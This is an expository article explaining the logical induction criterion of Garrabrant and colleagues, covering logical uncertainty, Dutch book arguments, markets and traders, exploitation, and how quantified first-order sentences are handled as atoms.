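# Logical induction: its criterion, its first-order sentences and its true-or-false atoms

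## What problem does logical induction address?

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to sentences of logic and mathematics and revise them as it thinks longer. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set it out in *Logical Induction* (2016): Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. The paper gives a standard for judging such probabilities and an algorithm that meets it. Very roughly, each probability is a price at which the reasoner will buy or sell bets, and the standard is that no quickly computable betting strategy can make unlimited money from those prices at limited risk.

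The logical induction algorithm works only on true-or-false sentences. To apply it to a problem, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature or the behaviour of a program, one must first restate the problem as true-or-false variables with logical relations between them. The reason to do this is that logical induction addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the gap with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. A person can know exactly which program the computer runs and still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss the person didn't see. Or the person may have all the relevant information but not have done the calculation, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even.

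Uncertainty about the coin is *empirical*, because someone has to look to find out how it landed. The digit can be worked out by thinking alone, so uncertainty about it is *logical*. Most practical cases involve both kinds. For example, an engineer may be unsure what load a bridge will carry, and also unsure what the known equations imply about a bridge under that load.

A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of π in a moment, so anyone unsure of that digit could just compute it. Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks instead about the 10^100th digit, which as far as Yuan knows nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a chance of about one in ten, even though nothing about the digit is random. Yuan's second example is the chance that some very large number N is prime. Before anyone tries dividing N by anything,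 a reasonable guess is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

Mathematicians also hold opinions of this sort about conjectures. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, doesn't help in working out how large the increase should be.

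### Some vocabulary

An *atom* is a sentence that we treat as a single true-or-false unit, ignoring any inner structure. "It is raining" and "the street is wet" can both be atoms. *Connectives* join atoms into larger sentences. "Not A" is true when A is false, "A and B" is true when both parts are, and "A or B" is true when at least one part is. "If A then B" is true unless A is true and B is false. This is looser than everyday usage because A and B need not be related. For example, "if the moon is made of cheese, it is raining" is true because the moon isn't made of cheese. A *logical sentence* is an atom or any compound of atoms and connectives.

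A *truth assignment* gives each atom the value true or false, and the connectives then determine the value of every compound sentence. Two atoms allow four assignments, and only the one with rain and a dry street makes "if it is raining, the street is wet" false. In logical induction, a *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language.

The number of truth assignments doubles with each new atom. Twenty atoms allow about a million, and sixty allow more than a billion billion. Computer scientists usually consider a method's growth manageable if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that on a problem of size n, the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes about n² steps, but going through every truth assignment for n atoms does not,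 because it takes 2ⁿ steps.

*Predicates* and *quantifiers* express the structure inside a sentence. "x is prime" is a predicate, which is true when x is 7 and false when x is 8. The quantifiers are "for all" and "there exists". "There exists an x such that x is prime and x is even" is true because 2 is both prime and even. "For all x, if x is prime then x is odd" is false for the same reason. The language with all of these devices is called *first-order logic*.

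*Axioms* are the sentences that a theory takes as its starting points, and *theorems* are the sentences that follow from them by the rules of proof. One such rule lets us conclude B from A and "if A then B". The standard axioms for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, with addition and multiplication, make up *Peano arithmetic*. Write S(x) for the number that comes after x. Two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Since 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)), we can prove the theorem "1+1=2" by writing 1 + 1 = S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)) = 2. A true claim about a particular digit of pi is also a theorem, with a much longer proof, because Peano arithmetic can describe the computation of that digit, and the steps of the computation are the proof.

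A program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another, forever. But no program, however fast the computer, can decide for every sentence whether it will ever appear on the list.

### Why coherent probabilities leave no room for doubt about pi

Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability with respect to all logical consequences. Yuan states this as three rules: a sentence that must be true has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). For example, if the chance of rain is 0.3 and the chance of rain with wind is 0.1, the chance of rain without wind must be 0.2.

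If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so the two have the same probability. By the third rule, P(B) equals P(A and B) plus a nonnegative term, so P(A) ≤ P(B). This means a coherent reasoner can't be more confident in a claim than in any of its consequences.

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this law, that a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, to the digits of pi. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1+1=2, and cannot give the claim a probability of one in ten. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the claim's negation, and the claim gets probability 0.

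The law P(A) ≤ P(B) holds only when "if A, then B" follows logically from what the reasoner takes for granted, meaning that it is true in every world that fits the axioms. A coherent reasoner can therefore be uncertain whether a coin came up heads. If it did, then "if 1+1=2, the coin came up heads" is true by the loose definition of "if ... then", but it is false in other worlds that fit the axioms, where the coin came up tails. The digit's value follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so it is the same in every such world, and a coherent reasoner has to be certain of it.

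A coherent reasoner already believes every consequence of its beliefs, a condition philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Real reasoners fall far short of this. Abram Demski borrows an example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. Marin Mersenne, the seventeenth-century French scholar, believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. A proof in 1903 showed that it isn't, so Mersenne's belief, combined with his correct beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1. By the standard of coherence, his beliefs were defective in the same way as those of someone who thinks that rain and no rain each have an 80% chance, which seems harsh.

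A coherent reasoner can be unsure about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and can revise its other probabilities when it learns that one of these sentences is true. Yuan's example of such a sentence is that Peano arithmetic contains no contradiction. But a coherent reasoner cannot change its probabilities just because it has thought for another hour.

### The Dutch book argument

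The best-known reason for keeping probabilities coherent comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who argued in the 1920s and 1930s that incoherent beliefs can cost money. They treated probabilities as prices. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.8 will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. If the same person gives "no rain" a probability of 0.4, they will also pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it doesn't rain. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so the buyer loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and it can't be made against someone whose prices are coherent.

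*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, repeats a point that Ellery Eells made in 1990. A bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the other party doesn't. For example, if someone prices the ticket "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can win by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7 and selling it if it isn't. A bookmaker who has peeked at a hidden coin can also win, but that isn't a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different. Every reasoner is vulnerable to some such bookmaker, because only a logically omniscient reasoner would be safe from them all and none exists.

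The argument for coherence works well for uncertainty about rain, but applied to uncertainty about arithmetic, it implies that everyone is irrational.

### Attempts before 2016

The statistician I. J. Good illustrated the problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) with the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. He wrote that a probability of about 1/10 is natural for betting purposes, yet the theory allows only 0 or 1. He proposed weakening the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, so that it applies only "if you have seen that E and F are equivalent". A reasonable set of beliefs can then become unreasonable when somebody proves something new. Good thought the change was worth making for practical reasons, since chess players and applied mathematicians often save time by assuming a theorem that merely seems very likely.

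In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed related ways to weaken both coherence and the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant and colleagues consider his methods ultimately unsatisfactory but similar in spirit to their own. They object that all these repairs remove a constraint without replacing it, so any probability is allowed until someone proves the equivalence. Good's rule, for example, permits a probability of either 1/10 or 9/10 for a given value of the millionth digit of pi.

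Another line of work described what beliefs should look like once the reasoning is finished. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, gave the notion of coherence for first-order sentences that the 2016 paper uses. Yuan credits Gaifman with the theorem that probabilities over sentences are coherent exactly when they come from a probability distribution over models, which are mathematical structures in which all the axioms are true. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that it is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution. Gaifman and Snir (1982) describe the same link in terms of worlds, pairing each sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true.

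Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a way to generate such a distribution. The process draws random sentences forever, discarding any that contradict the sentences already kept. A sentence's probability is the chance that it is eventually kept. No computer can run this process exactly, because none can recognise every consistent set of sentences. But a computer can approximate the result by searching for contradictions for a limited time, backtracking when it finds one, and raising the time limit with each new sample. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, constructs another distribution, but a year later Will Sawin and Demski showed that no computable process approximates it.

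Approximating a coherent distribution in the limit is a weak achievement, because a reasoner can do it while holding unreasonable beliefs for an arbitrarily long time. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program run on the input 7, with one claim that it outputs 0 and another that it outputs 1. The two claims can't both be true, but a reasoner could assign 100% probability to each until the program finishes, and only then correct itself. If it did the same with every other program, it would still be coherent in the limit. A useful standard must therefore also constrain what the reasoner believes before the answer is known.

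The 2016 paper draws on research into betting markets. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied traders who each hold a fixed opinion about a repeated event and stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises its long-run growth (the *Kelly* rule). They proved that the market price is then the average of the traders' opinions, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one puts the chance of the event at 80% and the other at 40%. The price of a $1 ticket is 60 cents. The first trader stakes $25 on the event, and the second stakes $16.67 against it. If the event happens, they end up with $66.67 and $33.33, and the next price is about 67 cents. The price has adjusted to the outcome, although neither trader's opinion has changed. Each trader's new share of the wealth equals the probability that Bayes'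 theorem would give for that trader being right, starting from even odds.

The market also predicts nearly as well as its best trader. Beygelzimer and colleagues penalize each forecast by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. They show that the market's total penalty exceeds any given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the excess is at most about 4.6, regardless of the number of rounds and even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

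Those bets all pay out at the end of the round, but a bet on a mathematical conjecture may take centuries to pay out, or never do so if the axioms don't settle the conjecture. The price of one sentence should also respond to the prices of others that are logically tied to it. Garrabrant and colleagues present their results as an extension of the market idea to events that are all the sentences of a formal language. They also use the bookmaker from the Dutch book argument, but allow only betting strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce, and count a reasoner as exploited only if its losses can grow without limit while the bettor's risk stays bounded. Someone who has already computed one digit of pi can still win 90 cents from such a reasoner, but under this weaker standard that loss doesn't count as exploitation.

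## What does the logical induction criterion say?

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Nearly all of the criterion's content is in the definitions of "market", "trader" and "exploits", which Garrabrant and colleagues build up in stages.

### Markets

The reasoner works in steps called days, numbered from 1. On day n it gives each sentence A a *price* Pₙ(A), a fraction from 0 to 1. A *share* of A, like a ticket in the Dutch book argument, is worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at the stated price, so if P₇(A) = 0.75, a share of A costs 75 cents on day 7. A *market* is a computable sequence of these price assignments, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, which means a single program can compute the price of any sentence on any day.

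The definition of a market allows absurd markets, which the criterion has to exclude. For example, the reasoner may price both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" at 90 cents, or price every sentence at zero forever.

The algorithm in the 2016 paper sets prices for only finitely many sentences each day. Such a list of sentences and prices is called a *belief state*, and any sentence missing from it has price 0. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence, in which the reasoner fills in one column per day.

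"Logical Induction" has the reasoner write its beliefs down to make clear what it already believes. Most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long row of ones adds up to an even number, and it's unclear whether they believed the answer before counting. In the spreadsheet, the reasoner's belief is the number in the cell, and anything it could work out with more time isn't a belief yet.

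### Deductive processes and plausible worlds

A *deductive process* settles the bets. It is a computable sequence of finite lists of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing everything on the list before it. On day n, the reasoner receives Dₙ and takes its sentences as true. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The lists could also come from mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database. But the definition doesn't mention proof, so the lists can hold sentences of any kind.

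As before, a world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". These rules treat a sentence that begins with a quantifier as a single atom.

Plausible worlds can be mathematically impossible. Before the list contains anything about what a program outputs on the input 7, there is a plausible world in which it outputs both 0 and 1. "1+1=2" is also false in some plausible worlds until the list rules them out. Garrabrant and colleagues allow this because a limited reasoner can't immediately see which worlds contain a contradiction, but it can check which truth assignments for the finitely many atoms on the list fit the list. As the list grows, it rules out more worlds, and these never become plausible again.

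### Traders

When a trader buys a share of A on day n, it gains the share and loses the price, so its position changes by A − Pₙ(A). A whole day's trade is a sum of such terms, each multiplied by a number of shares:

Tₙ = s₁ × (A₁ − Pₙ(A₁)) + s₂ × (A₂ − Pₙ(A₂)) + … + sₖ × (Aₖ − Pₙ(Aₖ))

A negative number of shares is a sale. The trader can sell shares it doesn't own, in which case it receives the price now and owes $1 per share if the sentence is true.

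Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with three sentences. On some day, a share of "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader who knows some arithmetic and doubts the conjecture buys four shares of "1+1=2", sells three of "1+1≠2" and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture. The trader pays $3.60 and receives $0.15 + $0.98, for a net cost of $2.47.

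To value this trade in a world, we count each sentence as 1 if true there and 0 if false. If 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader holds shares worth $4 and owes $1, so the trade is worth 4 − 1 − 2.47 = $0.53. If 1+1=2 and the conjecture is false, the trade is worth $1.53. If 1+1≠2 and the conjecture is true, the trader's four shares are worthless and it still owes $1, so the trade is worth −$3.47. A world where 1+1≠2 is plausible until the list rules it out.

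The same trade is always worth exactly zero at the day's prices, because the trader paid those prices. Every trade is therefore fair by the reasoner's own probabilities. A trader does well if the list later rules out the worlds in which its trades lose money.

The share numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are formulas, not fixed numbers. The trader writes them before the day's prices exist, and the prices go in afterwards. A formula may use only these building blocks:

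- the price of any sentence on any day up to and including day n
- rational numbers
- addition and multiplication
- the larger of two values, max(x, y)
- the "safe" reciprocal 1/max(1, x)

Multiplying by −1 gives subtraction, and −max(−x, −y) gives the smaller of two values. The ordinary reciprocal 1/x isn't allowed because it grows without bound near zero, whereas the safe version never divides by anything less than 1. For example, max(0, P₆(A) − P₇(B)) means that the trader buys a number of shares equal to A's price on day 6 minus B's price on day 7, in dollars, or none if the difference is negative. If those prices are 50 and 20 cents, the trader buys 0.3 of a share. Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact choice of blocks somewhat arbitrary. They need the formulas to be continuous, short enough to write down in the time available, and rich enough to pick out many kinds of mispricing.

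One trader in the paper compares the price of A with the price of "not not A" on day 5. It buys P₅(not not A) − P₅(A) shares of A and sells the same number of shares of "not not A". If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 60 cents, it buys 0.2 of a share of A for 8 cents and sells 0.2 of a share of "not not A" for 12 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel and the trader keeps 4 cents without having to estimate whether A is true or interpret what it means. If the prices are swapped, it sells A and buys "not not A" instead, and still makes 4 cents.

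A *trader* is a sequence of these trades, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, with one for each day.

### Exploitation

After n days, the trader's portfolio is the sum of its trades so far, with the actual prices filled in. Write W(A) for the truth value of A in world W, counted as 1 or 0. The value of the portfolio in W is then

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) = the sum, over every day i up to n and every sentence A, of (shares of A bought on day i) × (W(A) − Pᵢ(A))

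Now collect these values for all days and all worlds that are plausible on those days:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below but not bounded above. This means that, across all days, the trader's plausible losses stay within some fixed amount, but its plausible gains have no upper limit.

The simplest example in the paper is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader that buys one share of it every day. Say the sentence first appears on the list on day 10, and nothing listed earlier settles it. Until then, some plausible worlds make the sentence true and others make it false:

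| After day | Total spent | Worst plausible value | Best plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so n shares bought for n/2 dollars are worth n dollars. The net value of the trades never drops below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market.

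The reasoner can prevent this by changing its price. If it raises the price to $1 on day 10 and keeps it there, the trader's gain stops at $4.50. The reasoner still loses money, but the trader doesn't exploit it.

The outcome also changes if the list never settles the sentence. After n days, a trader that buys one share every day at 50 cents has a best plausible value of n/2 dollars and a worst of −n/2 dollars. Its possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit the market, even if the sentence is true.

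### Shares that never pay out

People often explain the market by imagining that the reasoner pays $1 to each holder of a share when the sentence appears on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues also use this picture, but they warn that it is incomplete and give an example where no share ever pays out.

Take two sentences A and B such that Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, spending $5 in total. The portfolio's value depends on the world:

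| A | B | Portfolio value |
|---|---|---|
| false | false | −$5 |
| true | false | +$5 |
| false | true | +$5 |
| true | true | +$15 |

At first, all four rows are plausible. When "A or B" appears on the list, it rules out the top row, and the portfolio is worth at least +$5 in every remaining world. Neither A nor B will ever appear on the list, so a rule that paid only on listed sentences would leave the trader $5 down forever. If the reasoner keeps offering the same prices, the trader can buy the same shares every day, add at least $5 each time, and so exploit the market.

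The reasoner's mistake is that its prices for A and B add up to only 0.5, when the two probabilities must add up to at least 1 once "A or B" is certain. If B were "not A", the trader wouldn't have to wait for the list, since exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world from the first day.

This way of valuing portfolios lets the criterion also constrain the prices of sentences the axioms don't settle. If a share paid out only once its sentence was confirmed, a share of such a sentence would be worthless, and the reasoner could price it at zero without penalty.

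Because the criterion values a trader's shares in plausible worlds, a trader can exploit a market that prices A at zero every day if the list never rules A out. The trader takes one free share each day. After n days, the lowest plausible value of its shares is zero and the highest is n dollars. The trader may never have a guaranteed profit, but the definition doesn't require one. It requires only that plausible losses be limited and plausible gains be unlimited.

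### The criterion

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. Such a market is a *logical inductor* over that process. If the process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict Peano arithmetic, we can also call the market a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

In slides from August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues write the criterion as a condition on every polynomial-time trader:

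if lowest plausible worth > −∞, then highest plausible worth < +∞

Both worths range over all days. Their informal version is that you can't easily win infinite money from such a market "unless you risk plausibly going arbitrarily into debt". The mathematician Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that if a polynomial-time trader keeps its risk within a limit, its profit from trading sentences is limited too. This is accurate as long as "risk" and "profit" refer to plausible values, not cash received.

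The criterion applies to each trader separately. It concerns what that trader could have made from a fixed sequence of prices. Unlike in a stock exchange, a trader's orders don't move the prices, and traders don't compete with one another. We need to consider many traders together only when we want an algorithm that produces good prices.

Whether a market satisfies the criterion also depends on the deductive process. A market that prices A at $1 forever may do well if A is on the list, but if "not A" is on the list, a trader can exploit it by selling a share of A every day. If the list ever contradicts itself, no world is plausible from then on. Each trader's set of portfolio values then stops growing, so it has an upper limit, and every market satisfies the criterion. The criterion is therefore informative only if the list is consistent.

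### Why traders have a time limit

A trader is *efficiently computable* if a single program can write down its trade for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader limited to n² steps has 100 steps on day 10 and a million on day 1,000. Each trader has its own polynomial, such as n² or n⁵⁰, and no single polynomial bounds them all. The limit applies only to writing the trade, so a trader may bet on sentences that it cannot decide itself.

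If traders had no time limit, the bookmaker who has already calculated a digit of pi could win again and again from any reasoner that has to price the digits before working them out. Such a trader could choose positions so far along that no polynomial-time program can reach them, and compute each digit before betting on it. It would never have more than $1 at risk if it waited for the list to settle one bet before making the next. A time limit on traders lets the reasoner do more computation than any one of them.

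The choice of polynomial time is mostly a matter of convenience. Polynomial-time programs are easy to combine, because one that calls another as a step still runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a "dumber" market that takes less time to compute. They add in their shorter 2017 paper that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". But the choice affects what the criterion guarantees, because a mispricing that only slower programs can detect may last forever without violating it.

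### Why trades are continuous formulas

A trader has to respond to prices, or it couldn't even buy the cheaper of two equivalent sentences. But the reasoner may need much more than polynomial time to work out the day's prices, so the trader can't calculate them in advance. A formula solves this problem because it can contain "the price of A today" as a symbol whose value is filled in later. The reasoner can also test any prices it is considering by putting them into the formula and calculating the resulting trades. The formulas are restricted to certain building blocks partly because a program can list all such formulas, whereas no program can list all continuous functions of the prices.

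The formulas must be continuous because the day's trades depend on the day's prices, while the reasoner tries to choose prices that leave those trades little to gain. For example, a trader might buy one share of A if the price is below 0.5 and sell one share otherwise. This trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, so there is no price at which it stops trading.

A continuous trader can come close to this behaviour by buying the following number of shares:

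max(−1, min(1, 10 × (0.5 − Pₙ(A))))

It buys one share if the price is 40 cents or less, half a share at 45 cents and nothing at 50 cents. It sells half a share at 55 cents and one share at 60 cents or more. The reasoner can prevent a trade by setting the price at 50 cents. More generally, if a continuous trader that trades shares in only one sentence buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Some traders buy at every price, but the reasoner can charge them $1 a share, at which they can't gain anything.

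The trader with the sudden jump would profit from a sentence constructed to be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It would buy the sentence below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, when the sentence is false, making at least 50 cents either way. With a fresh sentence of this kind for each bet, it would exploit any market in a language that can express such sentences, so no logical inductor would exist for that language if the criterion allowed this trader.

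Continuity prevents traders from reacting to arbitrarily small differences in price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to seeing the prices with only finite precision. The restriction matters little to a trader looking for a mispricing of some minimum size. For example, to detect that A's price is above 70 cents, the trader can use a formula that rises steadily from 0 at 70 cents to 1 at 71 cents. It then trades less than it would without the restriction when the price is within that one-cent range, and the same amount otherwise.

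### Comparison with the Dutch book standard

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the rule against Dutch books. The two standards differ in several ways:

| | Dutch book standard | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs under judgement | The prices at one moment | The whole infinite sequence of prices |
| Permitted bettors | Anyone, whatever they know or can compute | Traders whose trades a polynomial-time program can write |
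| Outcomes that count | Those that are logically possible | Worlds that are plausible given the list so far |
| What the reasoner must avoid | A single certain loss of any size | Unlimited gains by a trader whose losses are limited |

The first row has the most surprising consequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. One can take a logical inductor, set every price on day 23 to zero, and still have a logical inductor. A trader may do very well on day 23, but its share numbers are formulas in prices that lie between 0 and 1, so they and its winnings that day are finite, and finite winnings don't count as exploitation.

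No single belief state is therefore rational or irrational by this standard. Even a million days of prices can't show whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion, because that depends on the prices that follow. Today's prices alone either pass or fail the Dutch book standard, but every real reasoner fails it. A computer program can satisfy the logical induction criterion, but the criterion alone isn't enough to determine whether to trust today's price for a particular sentence.

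The logical induction criterion is weaker than coherence in some respects but stricter in another. Coherent probabilities may give 0 to a sentence that could be true. A bettor can then take a ticket on that sentence for free, but this isn't a Dutch book because the ticket might turn out to be worthless. The logical induction criterion forbids keeping such a price forever, as the example of the trader that collects free shares every day shows.

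### Logical inductors exist

The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that every deductive process has a computable sequence of belief states that satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to it. This isn't obvious, because a single sequence of prices has to withstand all of the infinitely many efficiently computable traders. The theorem covers any theory whose axioms a program can list, including Peano arithmetic and the usual axioms of set theory.

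Each deductive process has infinitely many logical inductors, because changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days gives another logical inductor. Two of them can disagree completely about any given sentence on any given day. The theorem guarantees that the prices are computable, meaning that some program produces them, but it puts no practical limit on how long the program takes.

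## What is an atom when sentences contain quantifiers?

Garrabrant and colleagues treat each quantified sentence as a single atom and rely on the deductive process to connect it with other sentences. A plausible world has to obey the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", but no rule for "for all" or "there exists". The deductive process therefore matters for most interesting claims about numbers, because they contain a quantifier. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about all even numbers above 2, and even the axiom x + 0 = x is short for "for all x, x + 0 = x".

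### Prime sentences

The approach comes from Enderton's textbook *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* (2001). A formula is *prime* if it begins with a quantifier or has no smaller formulas inside it. Every other formula is built from prime ones using connectives. In the 2016 paper, the atoms of arithmetic are the *prime sentences*. "1+1=2" and "7 > 1+1" are prime because neither contains a smaller sentence. "There exists an x such that x > 5 and x < 7" is also prime, despite the "and", because it begins with a quantifier.

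In the paper, "for all x, P(x)" is shorthand for "it is not the case that there exists an x such that not P(x)", so a "for all" sentence is strictly the negation of an atom. Enderton instead takes "for all" as basic and defines "there exists" from it, as does Martin (2018) in *Mathematical Logic*, a set of UCLA lecture notes. The choice makes little difference here, because either way the rules for connectives don't apply inside the scope of a quantifier.

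Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the following sentence:

If 1+1=2 and for all x, x > 0, then there exists a y such that for all z, if 7 > 1+1 then y+z > 2.

To find its atoms, we take the sentence apart from the outside and stop whenever we reach a quantifier. The outermost connective is "if ... then". Its first half joins "1+1=2" to "for all x, x > 0", which the shorthand turns into "not" followed by a "there exists" sentence. Its second half begins with a quantifier, so we stop there. This leaves three atoms:

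- A: 1+1=2
- B: there exists an x such that not x > 0
- C: there exists a y such that for all z, if 7 > 1+1 then y+z > 2

The whole sentence is "if A and not B, then C". Three atoms allow eight truth assignments, and the sentence is false in only one of them, where A is true and both B and C are false.

"7 > 1+1" is a prime sentence, and a trader can buy shares in it, but it isn't one of the atoms of this sentence because it occurs only inside C. Under the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", its truth value has no bearing on C, so a world can make both "7 > 1+1" and C false. The meaning of the quantifiers rules out such a world. If 7 > 1+1 were false, then "if 7 > 1+1 then y+z > 2" would be true for every y and z, so C would have to be true.

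Sentences about computer programs usually contain quantifiers too. In the paper, if f and g are programs, "f(3) < g(3)" is shorthand for "for all x and y, if f outputs x on the input 3 and g outputs y on the input 3, then x < y". The parts about outputs are in turn shorthand for long arithmetical formulas that describe the programs. We can write the sentence without running either program, which matters if they are very slow.

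This also explains why a program can output both 0 and 1 on input 7 in some plausible worlds. The two claims are separate quantified sentences, and no connectives link them.

### Propositional consistency

A world is *propositionally consistent* if the value of every sentence follows from the values of its atoms by the rules for connectives. For example, W(A and B) must equal W(A) × W(B). The plausible worlds on day n are the propositionally consistent ones that make every sentence in Dₙ true. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their use of "world" is unusual, since the word normally refers only to consistent truth assignments.

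To build a propositionally consistent world, we can choose true or false for each atom however we like and then calculate the values of the compounds. No choice of values for the atoms can break the rules, because the rules only say how compounds depend on atoms. Many absurd worlds are therefore plausible at first. Every sentence in this table is a truth of logic, but some plausible worlds make the last four false until the list rules those worlds out:

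| Sentence | True in every plausible world from the start? |
|---|---|
| P(3) or not P(3) | Yes |
| If P(3) and P(4), then P(3) | Yes |
| For all x, P(x), or there exists an x such that not P(x) | Yes |
| If for all x, P(x), then P(3) | No |
| For all x, if P(x) then P(x) | No |
| If for all x, P(x), then for all y, P(y) | No |
| If 1+1=2, then 2=1+1 | No |

The third sentence is safe only because the shorthand turns it into "not B or B". The fifth is one of Martin's examples of a valid formula that truth tables can't establish, because its trivial part is inside the quantifier. The two halves of the sixth sentence differ only in the choice of letter, yet they are different atoms. The last sentence contains no quantifier, but "1+1=2" and "2=1+1" are still different atoms because "=" is just another predicate at the level of the connectives.

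### What a program can check

A world assigns a value to infinitely many sentences, so no program can inspect a whole one. It doesn't need to, because the list for any one day contains only finitely many atoms. Suppose the list says that a program outputs 0 or 1 on the input 7, and that it doesn't output both. The two atoms allow four truth assignments:

| Outputs 0 | Outputs 1 | Fits the list? |
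|---|---|---|
| true | true | no |
| true | false | yes |
| false | true | yes |
| false | false | no |

Each row that fits the list is part of some plausible world, because we can give the remaining atoms any values. We can use the same search to check whether the list already settles a given sentence, which it does if every truth assignment that fits the list gives the sentence the same value. The search is mechanical, but it becomes very slow as the number of atoms grows.

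No such method exists for the corresponding question about the whole of arithmetic, which is whether some world makes a given sentence A false and every theorem of Peano arithmetic true. Such a world exists exactly when Peano arithmetic doesn't prove A. A program that always answered the question correctly could therefore decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

The algorithm in the 2016 paper has to value portfolios in plausible worlds every day, so it needs a check for plausibility that always finishes. Treating quantified sentences as atoms provides one, though it admits absurd worlds for a while. If plausible worlds had to obey the rules for quantifiers from the first day, but not yet the axioms of arithmetic, a program couldn't always check even a finite piece of a world against an empty list. To check whether "A is false" can be part of a plausible world, it would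 have to decide whether A is *valid*, meaning true under every interpretation of its symbols. Enderton notes that no program can decide this for every first-order sentence.

### How quantifiers get their meaning

The connection between "for all x, P(x)" and "P(3)" has to arrive through the deductive process, like any other fact. Garrabrant and colleagues say in a footnote that the list must include the axioms of first-order logic, because they have assumed nothing about the language except that it has connectives. They name two kinds of axiom:

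- *Specialization*: what is true of everything is true of each particular thing. An example is "if for all x, P(x), then P(3)".
- *Distribution*: if everything with property P has property Q, and everything has property P, then everything has property Q.

Enderton's version has six groups of axioms. Besides these two, one group contains the sentences that truth tables alone can establish, one lets us put "for all x" in front of a formula in which x is not free, and two cover equality. Under the equality axioms, everything equals itself and equals can replace each other, which lets us derive each of "1+1=2" and "2=1+1" from the other.

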